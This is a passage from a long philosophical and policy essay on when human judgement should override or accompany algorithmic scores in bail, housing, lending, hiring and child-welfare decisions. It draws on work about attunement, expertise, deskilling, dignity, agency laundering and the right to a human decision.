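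Smith's defenders can reply that judgement is an ideal, "the standard to which human thinking should aspire", and that without an ideal nobody could say what these judges were doing wrong. This is a good defence of the concept, but it does little to support the advice that officials should have the last word. Whether they should depends on how often they live up to the ideal and how much harm they do when they don't.

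Smith also feared that people would rely on reckoning in situations that need judgement. An institution that shares this fear has to identify those situations, but Smith offers no test for doing so. He wrote that society would need a "carefully delineated map" of kinds of intelligence to assign tasks wisely between people and machines, and Mitchell thinks it still needs one. Some people would deny that there is any boundary between reckoning and judgement. If the right decision is the one with the best consequences, every decision is in principle a calculation, and the only question is whether people or machines calculate better.

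It seems more useful to divide each decision into parts than to sort whole decisions into political ones, which need judgement, and technical ones, which don't. Nearly every decision to detain someone or refuse them a benefit is political in some sense, so sorting them this way would give little guidance about where a formula may help. In a bail case, adding up the PSA's points is reckoning, and a person does it no better than a computer. Someone also has to decide whether the nine entries describe this defendant and where the threshold should be, and neither can be calculated from the entries. Those two decisions are the official's job, although a language model may be able to help with the first. Dividing the decision this way doesn't show the official which of a defendant's many unrecorded circumstances to ask about. That takes a practised eye, or *attunement*.

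Hauser also argues that systems such as credit scores now create parts of the reality they describe. For example, a person with a low score may have to pay a higher interest rate, and the higher payments may lead to a default. A reviewer who then compares the score with the person's finances will find that it fits, but won't see that the score helped cause the default. To discover that, the reviewer would have to ask how the person got into debt.

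### Cases and histories

In an article that SAGE Sociology (2023) featured on its podcast, the sociologist Barbara Kiviat argues that algorithms depend on treating people as *cases*, which obscures their stories and a kind of justice that often depends on those stories. A case has the same headings for everyone, so it can leave out the order of events, the motives and the circumstances that make up a person's story. Suppose one tenant lost a job, fell behind on the rent and repaid it after finding work, while another could have paid all along but waited until the landlord sued. Both records might show "rent arrears, settled".

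The kind of justice in question is *noncomparative*. *Discrimination is a Comparative Injustice*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, calls an injustice to someone comparative if it depends on how others have been or would have been treated, and noncomparative if it doesn't. A court commits a comparative injustice if it jails black defendants more often than white defendants in the same position. A ten-year jail sentence for everyone who misses a hearing would be a noncomparative injustice, because it would wrong each of them even though they were all treated alike.

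Records make comparative injustice easier to find, because everyone has an entry under the same headings. They help less in deciding what an individual deserves, since that often depends on why the person acted and what else they could have done. Kiviat is describing what records make easy, and people can still ask whether the headings are fair. She does not think stories should replace records. A judge who listens to each defendant's story may be more lenient towards some groups than others without noticing, and a table of the judge's decisions is the best way to find out.

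Kiviat later studied this problem among landlords with Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon. According to the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, they interviewed 88 people involved in leasing decisions in Durham, North Carolina, and San Jose, California. Some landlords judged applicants one at a time, and others set rules in advance for everyone. Both made exceptions for people with bad records. Waldman (2026) explains in *How Algorithms Make Exceptions* that smaller landlords might call an applicant to ask about a missed payment, while executives at larger companies imagined typical circumstances and wrote exceptions for whole categories, such as medical debt or student loans.

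Some of these exceptions had little to do with prediction. Duke Law's *Professor Sara Sternberg Greene discusses the impact of negative records* (2025) reports that screening companies had told large landlords that medical debt helped to predict missed rent, and the landlords still asked them not to count it. Landlords tended to see medical debt as bad luck, so it seemed wrong to them to hold it against someone, even if doing so improved the predictions. They made this noncomparative judgement by imagining a story behind the entry.

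The executives could forgive only what they could identify from the record. Landlords took credit-card debt as a sign of irresponsibility, but Greene notes that people in a medical emergency often pay by credit card. Two applicants with the same illness and bill could get opposite answers depending on how they had paid. Landlords who used rules made no exceptions for past evictions, because a rule that excused blameless tenants would also have excused the worst ones. One large landlord described turning away an applicant with two children, whose debts came from leaving an abusive relationship. The landlord sympathised, but believed that housing law required the same screening for everyone.

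Interviews like these are good evidence of how landlords reason, but they can't show whether the tenants who benefited from exceptions went on to pay their rent, or whether the landlords treated similar applicants alike. Smaller landlords were more flexible with people who could tell a sympathetic story, and some people are much better at this than others. A phone call that corrects a misleading record for one applicant can therefore be unfair to another who has the same history but explains it badly.

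### Measuring what a record misses

Few institutions have time to hear everyone's story, so it would help to know whom a record describes badly. In *Representation Fidelity*, Elstner and Potthast propose asking the people concerned what the decision-maker should know and comparing their accounts with their records. An account may add facts or detail, omit facts that the record contains, or contradict the record. Annotators count the pieces of information that the account adds, and this total is the "representation fidelity", so a higher value means a worse match, despite the name.

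One experiment used the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 loan applicants from the 1970s. Six language models each wrote five application letters for every applicant, 30,000 in all. One record describes a 21-year-old who wants 1,049 marks for "furniture/equipment", has an overdrawn account and has held a job for less than a year. In one of the letters, this applicant wants a computer workstation and a filing cabinet for a part-time bookkeeping business, has a probationary job in a district office, and is overdrawn by 175 marks after paying for a language course.

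Two experts annotated 47 of the letters and found an average of about 24 additions to the record. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.34 when they had to mark exactly the same words with the same label, and 0.77 when overlapping passages were enough. Elstner and Potthast also tested an automatic measure based on how far apart the words of the record and the letter are in meaning, but its correlation with the experts' totals was at most 0.48.

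The language models invented the extra facts, as instructed, so the experiment shows how to apply the method but can't show how much the bank left out about its real customers. The measure also gives a trivial detail as much weight as a decisive one, so a long letter full of small details will score higher than a short one that mentions a broken leg. Elstner and Potthast acknowledge that no particular total counts as good. They suggest that lending experts could weight each fact by its relevance, and a reviewer looking for exceptions would need that weighting.

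Their second paper, *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), uses people's own accounts to design the record. Each person in a training group, or someone who knows them, lists the facts they consider relevant. The institution keeps a fact as a feature only if a minimum share of people list it, because it can't reliably estimate the effect of a fact that almost nobody has. In the paper's results, a person's *coverage* is the share of their listed facts that the system keeps. The institution sets a floor for average coverage, chooses the most accurate version above that floor, and publishes the gaps between groups. It also tells each new person their coverage, and people with low coverage can go to a human reviewer.

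Elstner and Potthast tested this on 400 computer-generated people in four groups, with 570 possible facts.

| Minimum share who list a fact | Features kept | Average coverage | Coverage in the worst-covered group | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 539 | 99% | 99% | 69% |
| 2% | 236 | 92% | 71% | 72% |
| 10% | 95 | 70% | 54% | 67% |
| 45% | 10 | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The chosen 2% cut-off works against small groups. Two per cent of 400 people is 8, so the system drops any fact that fewer than 8 people list. If 7 of the 22 people in the smallest group, nearly a third, listed a fact, the system would still drop it unless someone outside the group listed it too. In the largest group, of 237, a fact would survive if only 8 people, about 3%, listed it. Average coverage was 93.5% in the largest group and 70.8% in the smallest.

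The researchers then scored 100 new people, and the only two with coverage below 75% belonged to the smallest group. One of them had listed 29 facts, and the system used 20. The method would send this kind of person to a human reviewer.

Low coverage did not go with poor predictions. The system was right about 72.7% of people in the smallest group and 73.4% in the largest. It was least accurate, at 63.3%, in the second-largest group, which had the highest coverage. These figures are rough because the groups were small and the people were artificial, but they give no reason to think that a reviewer who sees only low-coverage cases will find more of the formula's mistakes. The apparent accuracy gain from the 2% cut-off, about 3 percentage points, is also smaller than the paper's reported uncertainty of 4.6 points.

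Coverage depends on what people think is relevant to their case, and they may be wrong. Elstner and Potthast acknowledge this, and also that some people are better than others at describing their circumstances. Loan applicants also have a reason to leave out bad news. But the method would give a reviewer a list of the facts that the system ignored, which a score does not provide. For the person with 29 facts, the system ignored nine, and a reviewer could check in a few minutes whether any of them should change the decision.

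## Attunement, or judgement as skilled attention to the particular case

Somebody has to notice a fact before it can go on a list of ignored facts. On a home visit or at a hearing, that person is the official, who can't attend to everything in the room. Philosophers use the word *attunement* for several kinds of openness to what matters. The kind most relevant to decisions about people is a readiness, usually acquired through practice, to notice what matters in a particular situation. Officials acquire it only if their work gives them a chance to learn what matters, and a lot of official work gives them little chance.

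### Four ideas of attunement

In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger used the word *Stimmung*, which usually means mood but can also mean atmosphere or the tuning of an instrument. Katherine Withy translates it as "attunement" in *Heidegger on Being Affected* (2024). In her account, when people have an attunement such as fear or hope, things matter to them by appearing good or bad for what they are trying to do. A whole group can share an attunement. After a scandal, for example, frightened staff at a welfare office may see danger in untidy kitchens that they used to ignore. But fear makes things stand out whether or not they are dangerous, so attunement in this sense influences officials but is not yet a skill.

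*Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1991) describes something closer to a skill. It traces five stages in learning to drive or play chess. A novice driver changes gear at a fixed speed. An advanced beginner also listens for a straining engine, and a competent driver picks a goal and considers only what bears on it. A proficient driver senses straight away that the car is going too fast but still has to decide what to do, whereas an expert's foot simply lifts off the accelerator. In one informal test, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add numbers at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

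They suggest that ethical skill may develop the same way. A child who has learned never to lie tells a killer where a friend is hiding, and regrets it. The child then adopts a looser rule, and eventually learns to lie or tell the truth as the situation requires, without consulting any rule.

If experts don't follow rules, a points table can't fully capture what they do. This objection is weaker against systems that learn from examples, because they don't need written rules either. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) concedes that Hubert Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve, but raises a different objection. A model can assign a 60% probability to one reading of a situation, but in Shakeri's view it cannot recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. This is a claim about what machines are, and it gives a court no reason to expect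 worse forecasts from them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2024 essay *On attunement*, uses "attunement" to mean a "meaning-laden receptivity to the world". One of his examples is the novelist Zadie Smith, who hated Joni Mitchell's music for years until, after a visit to a ruined abbey, it moved her to tears. Carlsmith is interested in how people discover what is worth caring about, often without learning any new facts. A judge who spends a night in a jail might come away thinking that detention harms people far more than the court had assumed. That could change where the court sets its threshold, but it wouldn't help the judge notice which of the next fifty defendants was unusual.

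### Why acting on a reason takes attention

The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Attunement and Reason* (2026), defines attunement as an agent's readiness to attend to a target. He starts from Donald Davidson's argument about what it means to act on a reason. Suppose a judge knows that a defendant has a sick child at home, but releases the defendant only because the jail is full. The judge had a compassionate reason for the release but didn't act on it. Davidson argued that the reason people act on is the one that causes their action. Wu adds that a reason can't cause an action unless the person attends to it.

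In *Précis of Movements of the Mind*, Wu argues that starting an action involves attention. At any moment a person takes in many things and could respond to each in several ways. To act, the person has to connect one of those things to one response. Wu follows the psychologist William James in treating attention as the mind's selection of something in order to deal with it, so this selection counts as attention. Something must tip the selection one way, and Wu calls any internal factor that does so a *bias*, a neutral term that covers intentions, habits, emotions and the effects of training.

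A caseworker can't simply intend to notice the important fact, because they don't yet know what it is. Wu points out in *Movements of Mind. Post 4* that anyone who already had the fact in mind would have registered it. The bias in attention therefore has to be in place beforehand, and much of it comes from experience. Wu also distinguishes knowledge used as a premise from knowledge that steers attention. A caseworker who knows how neglected toddlers tend to behave may never write this down as a step in the argument, but that knowledge affects where they look.

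Wu's best evidence, reproduced in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, is a set of maps that the psychologists Timothy Donovan and Damien Litchfield made of people's eye movements as they searched an X-ray for anything abnormal. People with no training looked at conspicuous but medically unremarkable features. Trainees searched more widely, as if following a rule. The expert radiologist's gaze went to the anomaly. All of them intended to search, but nobody planned the individual eye movements.

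Noticing comes before deliberation. Wu, in *A Virtue of Attention*, imagines a new hospital doctor who sees an anomaly where an untrained person would see a smudge. The doctor thinks it is probably harmless and wonders whether it justifies an expensive scan. Philosophers have written at length about that question, but it would not have come up if the doctor hadn't noticed the anomaly. Wu extends the idea to ethics through *gist*, the overall character of a scene. Doctors who understand how health and disease are structured are ready to pick up the gist of an illness, and he thinks practically wise people are similarly ready to pick up the moral gist of a situation.

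The X-ray maps support the medical half of this comparison because they show attention changing with training, on a task where other doctors can eventually establish whether the anomaly was a tumour. People can't check moral gist in the same way unless they first agree on the right answers.

Wu also asks whether people are to blame for what they fail to notice. A father who leaves a toddler by a pool to check the football score is still responsible when the child falls in, even though a garden wall keeps him from seeing the fall. The child's mother, who is walking home on the other side of the wall, does not seem responsible. Wu thinks ordinary failures to notice are more like the mother's. An official on a home visit is more like the father, because the official's job is to look.

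### Silenced reasons and practical wisdom

Good judgement also involves disregarding some considerations. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what situations require. He doubts that anyone could reduce this sensitivity to rules, because however careful the rules were, applying them mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Kindness, for example, usually means sparing people's feelings, but sometimes the important fact is that somebody else has a right, and a kind person has to be able to tell when.

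McDowell also holds that for a virtuous person, duty *silences* temptations instead of outweighing them, so that they no longer count as reasons at all. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, gives the example of a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without realising. A virtuous person behind him sees that he has lost his money and returns it. A self-controlled person also returns it, but has to fight the thought that nobody would notice. A weak-willed person has the same thought and gives in.

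Wu explains the difference through attention. The virtuous person can see that the bill would be easy to keep, but isn't disposed to select that fact as a guide to action. The others are disposed to select it, so it competes with what they know they should do.

Several philosophers find silencing unrealistic. Simon Blackburn thought it required a "god-like nature". Jeffrey Seidman described a shopkeeper who could save his business only by dishonesty, and who surely loses something real by staying honest. Vigani replies that McDowell applies the idea only where virtue clearly requires something, and that the shopkeeper can recognise that his life will be worse in other ways. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that giving up the idea makes it hard to distinguish virtue from self-control.

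The narrow version suits official decisions fairly well. A parent's rudeness should have no weight, not even a small one, in a caseworker's decision about whether the parent gets a benefit. But the risk of a missed hearing and the harm of detention are both real reasons, and a judge has to weigh them. Few people could promise to ignore rudeness every time. A formula with no field for rudeness doesn't count it directly, but it may still affect the score through an entry that an irritated official made earlier.

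Aristotle called the wider ability *phronesis*, the practical wisdom to which Brian Cantwell Smith likened judgement. Boudreau, Wykretowicz and Fuks, writing about medicine, describe it as a capacity to move between general rules and the particulars of a situation. It includes judging what is at stake, what would count as a good outcome and how to bring one about. In *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023) add an awareness of what one doesn't know, such as a skilled emergency nurse remembering that a case that looks routine may be serious. Koutsikouri and colleagues argue that automated systems can't have this awareness because they need known data and fixed goals. That reasonably describes a points table, but a current language model can read a file and list the questions it leaves open.

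The psychologist Barry Schwartz and the political scientist Kenneth Sharpe give an example of practical wisdom from a Pennsylvania court. Judge Lois Forer had to sentence a man who had lost his job, panicked about feeding his family and robbed a taxi driver with a toy gun. She gave him 11 months, less than the minimum, and let him out during the day to work. He served the sentence and found another job. A higher court then insisted on the minimum, and Forer imposed it and resigned. Her original sentence seems wise, but we can't tell from one success whether she could reliably distinguish such men from others with equally sympathetic stories.

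### A score before a home visit

Suppose a school reports that a nine-year-old has missed a lot of lessons, and a caseworker visits the family. She fills in a form about food, heating, sleeping arrangements and earlier reports, and all the answers are reassuring. But she notices that when she asks the mother something, the child answers. The child also knows when the baby's medicine is due, and the mother doesn't seem to. Perhaps the mother is ill and the child is running the household. If so, the family needs help at home, and a warning letter about attendance would be useless.

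In Wu's terms, a risk score seen before the visit is one more bias on the caseworker's attention, and it can help or hurt. A low score might lead her to expect a routine call, fill in the form and leave. A high score might make her stay longer and notice more, but it might also make her look for violence, so that a child who answers for a parent seems to be hiding something.

Scores could lead caseworkers to miss more problems overall, even if high scores help them notice some. In an invented example, a child is secretly caring for a parent in each of 100 families. Without scores, caseworkers notice this in 60 of them. With scores, they notice it in 80% of the high-scoring families but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. The form has no field for this problem, so most of these families, say 80, score low and get less attention. Caseworkers then notice the problem in 16 high-scoring families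 and 32 low-scoring ones, or 48 in all, down from 60.

Different figures would reverse the result, and a score might do more good by directing attention to problems it does capture. If the caseworker also saw the reasons for the score, an entry such as "absent most Tuesdays" might prompt her to ask what happens on Tuesdays.

### When practice produces skill

Experienced officials often feel that they can read people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when such a feeling deserves trust. Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were impressive, so they expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and people must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback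 to learn which cues to rely on. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can become just as confident when neither condition is met.

Chess meets both conditions, so using it as a model for ethics favours the case for ethical expertise. A chess player wins or loses, and a driver gets round the bend or skids. Dreyfus and Dreyfus admit that ethics lacks such a clear test, and they can define ethical expertise only as doing what accepted ethical experts do and approve of.

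For officials, much depends on what they find out afterwards.

| Official | What the official could learn | How soon | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency doctor | Whether a patient sent home has to return | Days or weeks | Whether some admitted patients could have gone home |
| Bail judge | Whether a released defendant misses court | Weeks or months | Whether a jailed defendant would have come |
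| Recruiter | How a new employee performs | Months | How rejected applicants would have performed |
| Admissions officer | Students' grades | A year or more | How rejected applicants would have done |
| Caseworker | Whether someone reports the family again | Months or years | Harm that nobody reports |

Even the feedback in the second column may never reach the official unless the institution passes it on. The emergency doctor comes closest to meeting the conditions, which fits the evidence that doctors had information their bleeding score left out. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau listed chess masters and livestock judges among the professions with real experts, and court judges, admissions officers and people who select staff among those whose experts performed poorly. Radiologists fit Wu's account less well. Kahneman later remarked that they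 hear little about whether their diagnoses were right, so some of their skill must come from training on images with known answers.

A job can also call for several skills and provide feedback on only some of them. Kahneman and Klein call the result *fractionated* expertise. A caseworker learns within seconds whether a question has made a parent relax or stop talking, and within a few minutes whether an odd remark had a simple explanation. Over hundreds of visits, the caseworker could become very good at finding things out but learn little about predicting which children will come to harm over the next two years. This is a reason to trust experienced officials more when they report a fact than a feeling about the future, and to let a score or a model do more of the forecasting.

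### Telling a sense of fit from prejudice

Wu thinks that expertise and many unfair biases work through the same mechanism. In some philosophy departments, the people chairing talks kept calling on professors before students. Most didn't mean to exclude students, but their attention went to the people their profession had taught them to value. The departments responded with a rule that students ask the first few questions. Wu hopes that fair attention can eventually become automatic too, but he says that nobody can work out by reflection alone which biases are operating.

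An official therefore can't tell skill from prejudice by how a judgement feels, and experienced colleagues may not be able to tell either. If accepted experts set the standard, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus propose for ethics, staff who share a prejudice will teach it to recruits and praise them for learning it.

A useful first check is to ask what the official saw. McDowell's kind person needn't be able to name the virtue involved, and experts often can't say why their attention went where it did, but they can usually point to what they noticed. A colleague can check an observation like "the child answered for her mother", but not an impression like "that family isn't right". The office can then ask whether the same observation would have worried the caseworker in a richer home, and test this with practice files that differ only in the family's name or address.

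Counting how often a caseworker's worries are confirmed is better still. Suppose a caseworker visits 100 families in each of two neighbourhoods and records a worry about 30 in each. Full assessments then confirm 18 of the worries (60%) in the first neighbourhood and 6 (20%) in the second, which suggests that it takes less to worry the caseworker in the second. The assessors mustn't know which families caused worry, or they may simply agree with the caseworker. They also need to assess some families who caused no worry, to find out what the caseworker missed.

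### Whether handing over routine cases wears skill away

Aristotle thought that people become generous by repeatedly deciding how much to give, to whom and when. Some philosophers conclude that if machines take over routine decisions about loans, hiring and punishment, people will lose the practice through which they acquire judgement. This could happen even if all the machines' decisions were fair and accurate.

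In Dreyfus and Dreyfus's account of expertise, chess masters can make fine distinctions because they have met a very wide range of positions. By the same reasoning, if software settles every ordinary case and sends the caseworker only the strange ones, the caseworker may gradually lose the sense of what ordinary families are like, and with it the ability to see what is strange.

Medicine provides some direct evidence. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to highlight growths in the bowel during some examinations. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients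 or workload may explain part of the fall. Koutsikouri and colleagues also cite research in which people who worked with AI advice lost some of the knowledge that had distinguished them from one another.

Professional players of the board game Go, by contrast, made better moves after programs began to beat the best humans. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) reported this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, which analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. The players still had to choose every move in their own games, and could use a program afterwards to see where they had gone wrong. In the Polish centres, the AI pointed out growths while the doctor was still looking. Two studies from such different fields can't establish why the results differed, but they suggest that a machine does less damage to skill,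 and may even build it, when people commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's.

The argument from lost practice also assumes that the practice was producing skill. A bail judge who never learns how most decisions turned out may gain little but confidence from another thousand routine hearings. A court that automated these hearings would lose less than the Aristotelian argument implies, except perhaps from the minority of judges who do better than the tool. Emergency doctors, or caseworkers learning how to get a frightened child to talk, have much more to lose.

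## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on accuracy

If a system made bail decisions as accurately as judges do, many people would still want a judge to decide. Philosophers and lawyers have offered several reasons for this, some of which would hold even if the judge and the system always reached the same result.

The reasons don't all call for the same kind of human involvement. Under the most demanding arrangement, a judge decides every case. A court could instead let the system decide but make an official accountable for the decisions, which means explaining the choice of system, defending it and taking the blame if it was a bad one. Or a person could review only the decisions that somebody appeals. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people take part in every automated decision, because they build the system and choose its data. A right to a human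 decision therefore means little unless someone has to exercise judgement after the system has assessed the particular person.

### Dignity and the duties of a role

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that judges and doctors owe the people before them a human decision, even if an AI system would reach the same conclusion. The argument has three premises:

1. Everyone is entitled to *recognition respect*, the respect due to people simply because they are moral agents.
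2. When a judge or doctor makes a life-changing decision about someone, this respect requires them to "bear the moral weight" of it. They must endorse the decision for this person, aware of what it will mean for that person's life.
3. An AI system cannot bear this weight, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability.

So a judge who only reads out a system's sentence wrongs the defendant, even if the sentence is correct. Susienka thinks the practice also harms the people who hand over their decisions. A judge who has to send people to prison under a harsh law keeps having to ask whether the law is right, while someone who only passes on a system's results can more easily stop asking.

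Huq distrusts arguments from dignity because the word is vague, and he cites a survey that found five different meanings in opinions of the US Supreme Court. Susienka's version is specific enough to escape most of this criticism, but the recognition it calls for is hard to enforce. A court can require a judge to sign every decision, but it can't easily make the judge think about what each one means for the defendant. Because a judge with three minutes for each case may not do so, a right to a human decision gives the defendant only a chance of recognition.

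The argument also allows the use of scores, since a judge who reads a score and then makes up their own mind satisfies all three premises. Susienka doubts that letting a person override the system would be enough, because reviewers would seldom do so and might serve mainly to take the blame for its errors, but this is a prediction about how reviewers behave.

Susienka accepts that some people might prefer an AI judge, for instance if human courts have been biased against them, and would not stop them from having one. If defendants can decline a human decision, the argument supports a right to request one, and courts need not impose it on everyone. But a defendant can't waive the harm to judges. Of the arguments considered here, this one most clearly requires a human to decide. It applies best to courts and hospitals, where officials have special duties to the people before them, and less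 clearly to lenders.

### Responsibility and agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, describe a business owner who wants to replace older employees with cheaper contractors. She hires a consultant, knowing that the consultant will recommend this, and then points to the report as her reason. They call this *agency laundering*. An institution launders its agency when it

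- has the power and authority to make a decision,
- lets something else settle the decision in practice,
- credits that thing's conclusions with qualities such as neutrality or reliability, and
- thereby obscures its own authority over the decision.

The argument against laundering decisions through an automated system is that people with power over others should answer for how they use it, and nobody can hold them to account without seeing that the decision was theirs. On this argument, an institution should not use a system in a way that hides its own choice.

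Rubel and colleagues apply this to the Houston school district, which used a commercial system called EVAAS to rate teachers by their students' test results. The district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers rated "ineffective", and it stressed the system's rigour and reliability. But even a reliable measure of students' progress doesn't show how far their teachers were responsible for it. The district had chosen to dismiss teachers on the basis of these ratings, and it obscured that choice by praising the software.

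These reasons lead to the opposite conclusion about the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge had seen a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but gave other reasons for the sentence, and the state's supreme court later held that such a score may not be the deciding factor. The sentence was therefore still visibly the judge's own decision.

Laundering doesn't require an algorithm, as the consultant example shows. Rubel and colleagues concede that committees and bureaucracies can serve the same purpose, though they think people trust mathematical models too readily and find them harder to criticise. A human reviewer doesn't necessarily prevent laundering. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human oversight can let agencies and vendors shirk accountability for their systems. For example, a caseworker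 who has to approve 60 scores a day may take the blame for a tool that head office chose. Green proposes that institutions oversee the use of algorithms instead of relying on individual reviewers.

This argument therefore requires the people who made the important choices to answer for the decision. A school board that announced its chosen measure and cut-off, and defended both in public, might still treat teachers badly, but it would not be laundering its agency.

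### Ownership of the decision

An official who has no wish to hide anything may still lose control of a decision. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, calls a decision *authentic* if it fits the values that the person making it sincerely holds. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. It is valuable for people to make authentic decisions.
2. An opaque system may apply values that its user does not share, and the user often has no way to find out.
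3. People who rely on such systems therefore risk acting against their own values without knowing it.

One of his examples is Hallie, a hiring manager who wants to be fair but has more than 250 applications to read. A filter picks out 15, she interviews six of them, and the person she hires does well. But the filter may have rejected equally good candidates because of something irrelevant in their CVs. If a human assistant had sorted the applications, Hallie could have asked how, and she would have thrown the list away if the assistant had wanted "the right kind of people". When she asks the company that makes the filter, it replies that the answer is a business secret.

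Karlan also imagines a manager who doesn't care about fairness and agrees with the biased assistant. Her decision is authentic, but nothing about it seems good. The value of authenticity is even more doubtful for public officials, whose job is to apply the law's priorities. If a judge privately believes that every shoplifter belongs in jail, it may be good for a system to keep the judge from acting on that belief. The argument for authenticity is more persuasive for values that belong to the role, such as fairness, but the institution can check that a system respects those. Karlan accepts that other values can outweigh authenticity, and that basic information about how a system works would often be enough to protect authenticity.

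Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, defends relying on guidance that nobody can inspect. A child may avoid a hot stove because they know it burns, or only because a parent told them to. The first is *knowing conformity* and the second *mere conformity*, but both prevent the burn. Similarly, a bank manager can follow a model's risk category without being able to explain it, if the model reliably identifies businesses that will repay. Ferreira calls this a *division of deliberative labour* and compares it to following a doctor's advice. In this view, it doesn't diminish the manager's agency, because it lets the bank and its customers do things that they couldn't work out alone.

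Ferreira acknowledges that mere conformity has a drawback. A manager who notices that the model uses customer reviews, but not how much weight it gives them, may rely on reviews too heavily in other cases. The defence also depends on the process working, which Ferreira thinks can be judged only by its outcomes. Because of selective labels, banks and courts see only some of those outcomes.

The ownership argument, then, requires whoever answers for the decision to know what the system favours. It doesn't generally require a human to decide, though courts may be an exception. Ferreira allows that conformity alone is not enough where the participants themselves need to understand, and some philosophers think this is true of legal judgements. If so, a judge can't adopt a recommendation that nobody can explain.

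### An individual hearing

A common complaint about scores is that they judge people by what others have done. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, explains that a risk score reports how often an outcome occurred among people with similar records. The philosophers Ronald Dworkin and R. A. Duff both object to treating someone as dangerous on this basis. Their argument can be put like this:

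1. The state must respect each person as someone who decides for themselves how to act.
2. To detain a person because similar people offended is to treat that person's choice as already made.
3. The state should therefore not detain people on the basis of group statistics, however accurate they are.

*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article based on Hannah Arendt's political thought, argues that more data about a person would still describe *what* they are and not *who* they are. It also emphasises Arendt's idea that people can always begin something new, which a system that works from past data can't anticipate.

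Judges, like automated scores, generalise from other people's behaviour. A judge who expects a defendant with a steady job to come back to court is relying on experience with other defendants who had jobs. If it is wrong to detain someone because of how similar people behaved, it is wrong whether the prediction comes from a judge or a score. This objection therefore applies to any detention based on a prediction, and gives no reason to prefer a human decision.

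Jorgensen interprets the right to be "treated as an individual" more narrowly, as a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. Statistical prediction is acceptable if people can know and control the facts that count against them, and if any burdens they can't avoid are fairly distributed or outweighed by benefits to the same people. The PSA meets the first condition in part, because its points table is public, but its use of age is harder to justify because defendants can't control their age. Jorgensen concludes that the most common uses of algorithmic tools in bail decisions fail the test, though a judge who was harsher on young defendants would fail it too.

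Another argument is that people affected by a serious decision should be able to answer the case against them, by correcting its facts or asking for an exception. A score takes no account of what they would say, the argument goes, so somebody or something must consider their reasons before the decision is final. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one person looked into it. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) makes the related complaint that predictive algorithms in court can assess people without any input from them.

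Listening to a defendant no longer clearly requires a person, because a current language model can change its recommendation in response to the defendant's explanation. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* objected that it makes no sense to try to convince an algorithm and that people can only try to game it, which was fair to say of a points table. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can meaningfully assess each case on its own merits. Now that systems can respond to reasons, this claim needs support from something like Susienka's argument that people deserve recognition from another person.

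Another proposal is to build some of the protection into the rule. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests judging a rule by how far it is tailored to the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. A system could meet such a standard without a human decider, for example by not recommending detention when its prediction is very uncertain.

For most decisions, the right to answer requires only an appeal. But when a decision does immediate harm, the hearing has to come before the decision, because a defendant who wins an appeal after two weeks in jail may already have lost a job.

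### Consistency and avoidable errors

There is also a moral case for letting the system decide, based on the principle that like cases should be treated alike. Court records show that human decisions vary with who makes them, while a fixed formula gives the same score to everyone with the same record. On this view, replacing officials with a formula removes one kind of injustice, even if the formula makes just as many mistakes.

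Suppose two judges rank defendants by risk in the same order, but the strict one jails 50 in every 100 and the lenient one jails 20. For 30 in every 100 defendants, freedom depends on which judge they get. This is unfair to those among the 30 who get the strict judge, whether or not they would have come to court if released.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that machines make a different kind of decision from humans, not just a more consistent one, with more weight on what is easy to count and less on qualitative and moral considerations. Two people with the same record of missed court dates may not be like cases if one of them missed court only by going to the wrong courthouse. The choice of formula can also be arbitrary. Two formulas that each judge 70 of the same 100 people correctly could disagree about as many as 60 of the 100. If every employer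 used the same formula, an applicant it misjudged would be misjudged everywhere, whereas human recruiters who disagree might give that applicant another chance.

The case for an automated system is much stronger if it is also more accurate. Huq argues that machine learning will often make fewer errors than most human decision-makers on tasks that both can perform. He cites a study of domestic-violence cases estimating that following a model instead of judges could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* notes that he accepts that humans may do better at some decisions, so he isn't proposing to automate everything.

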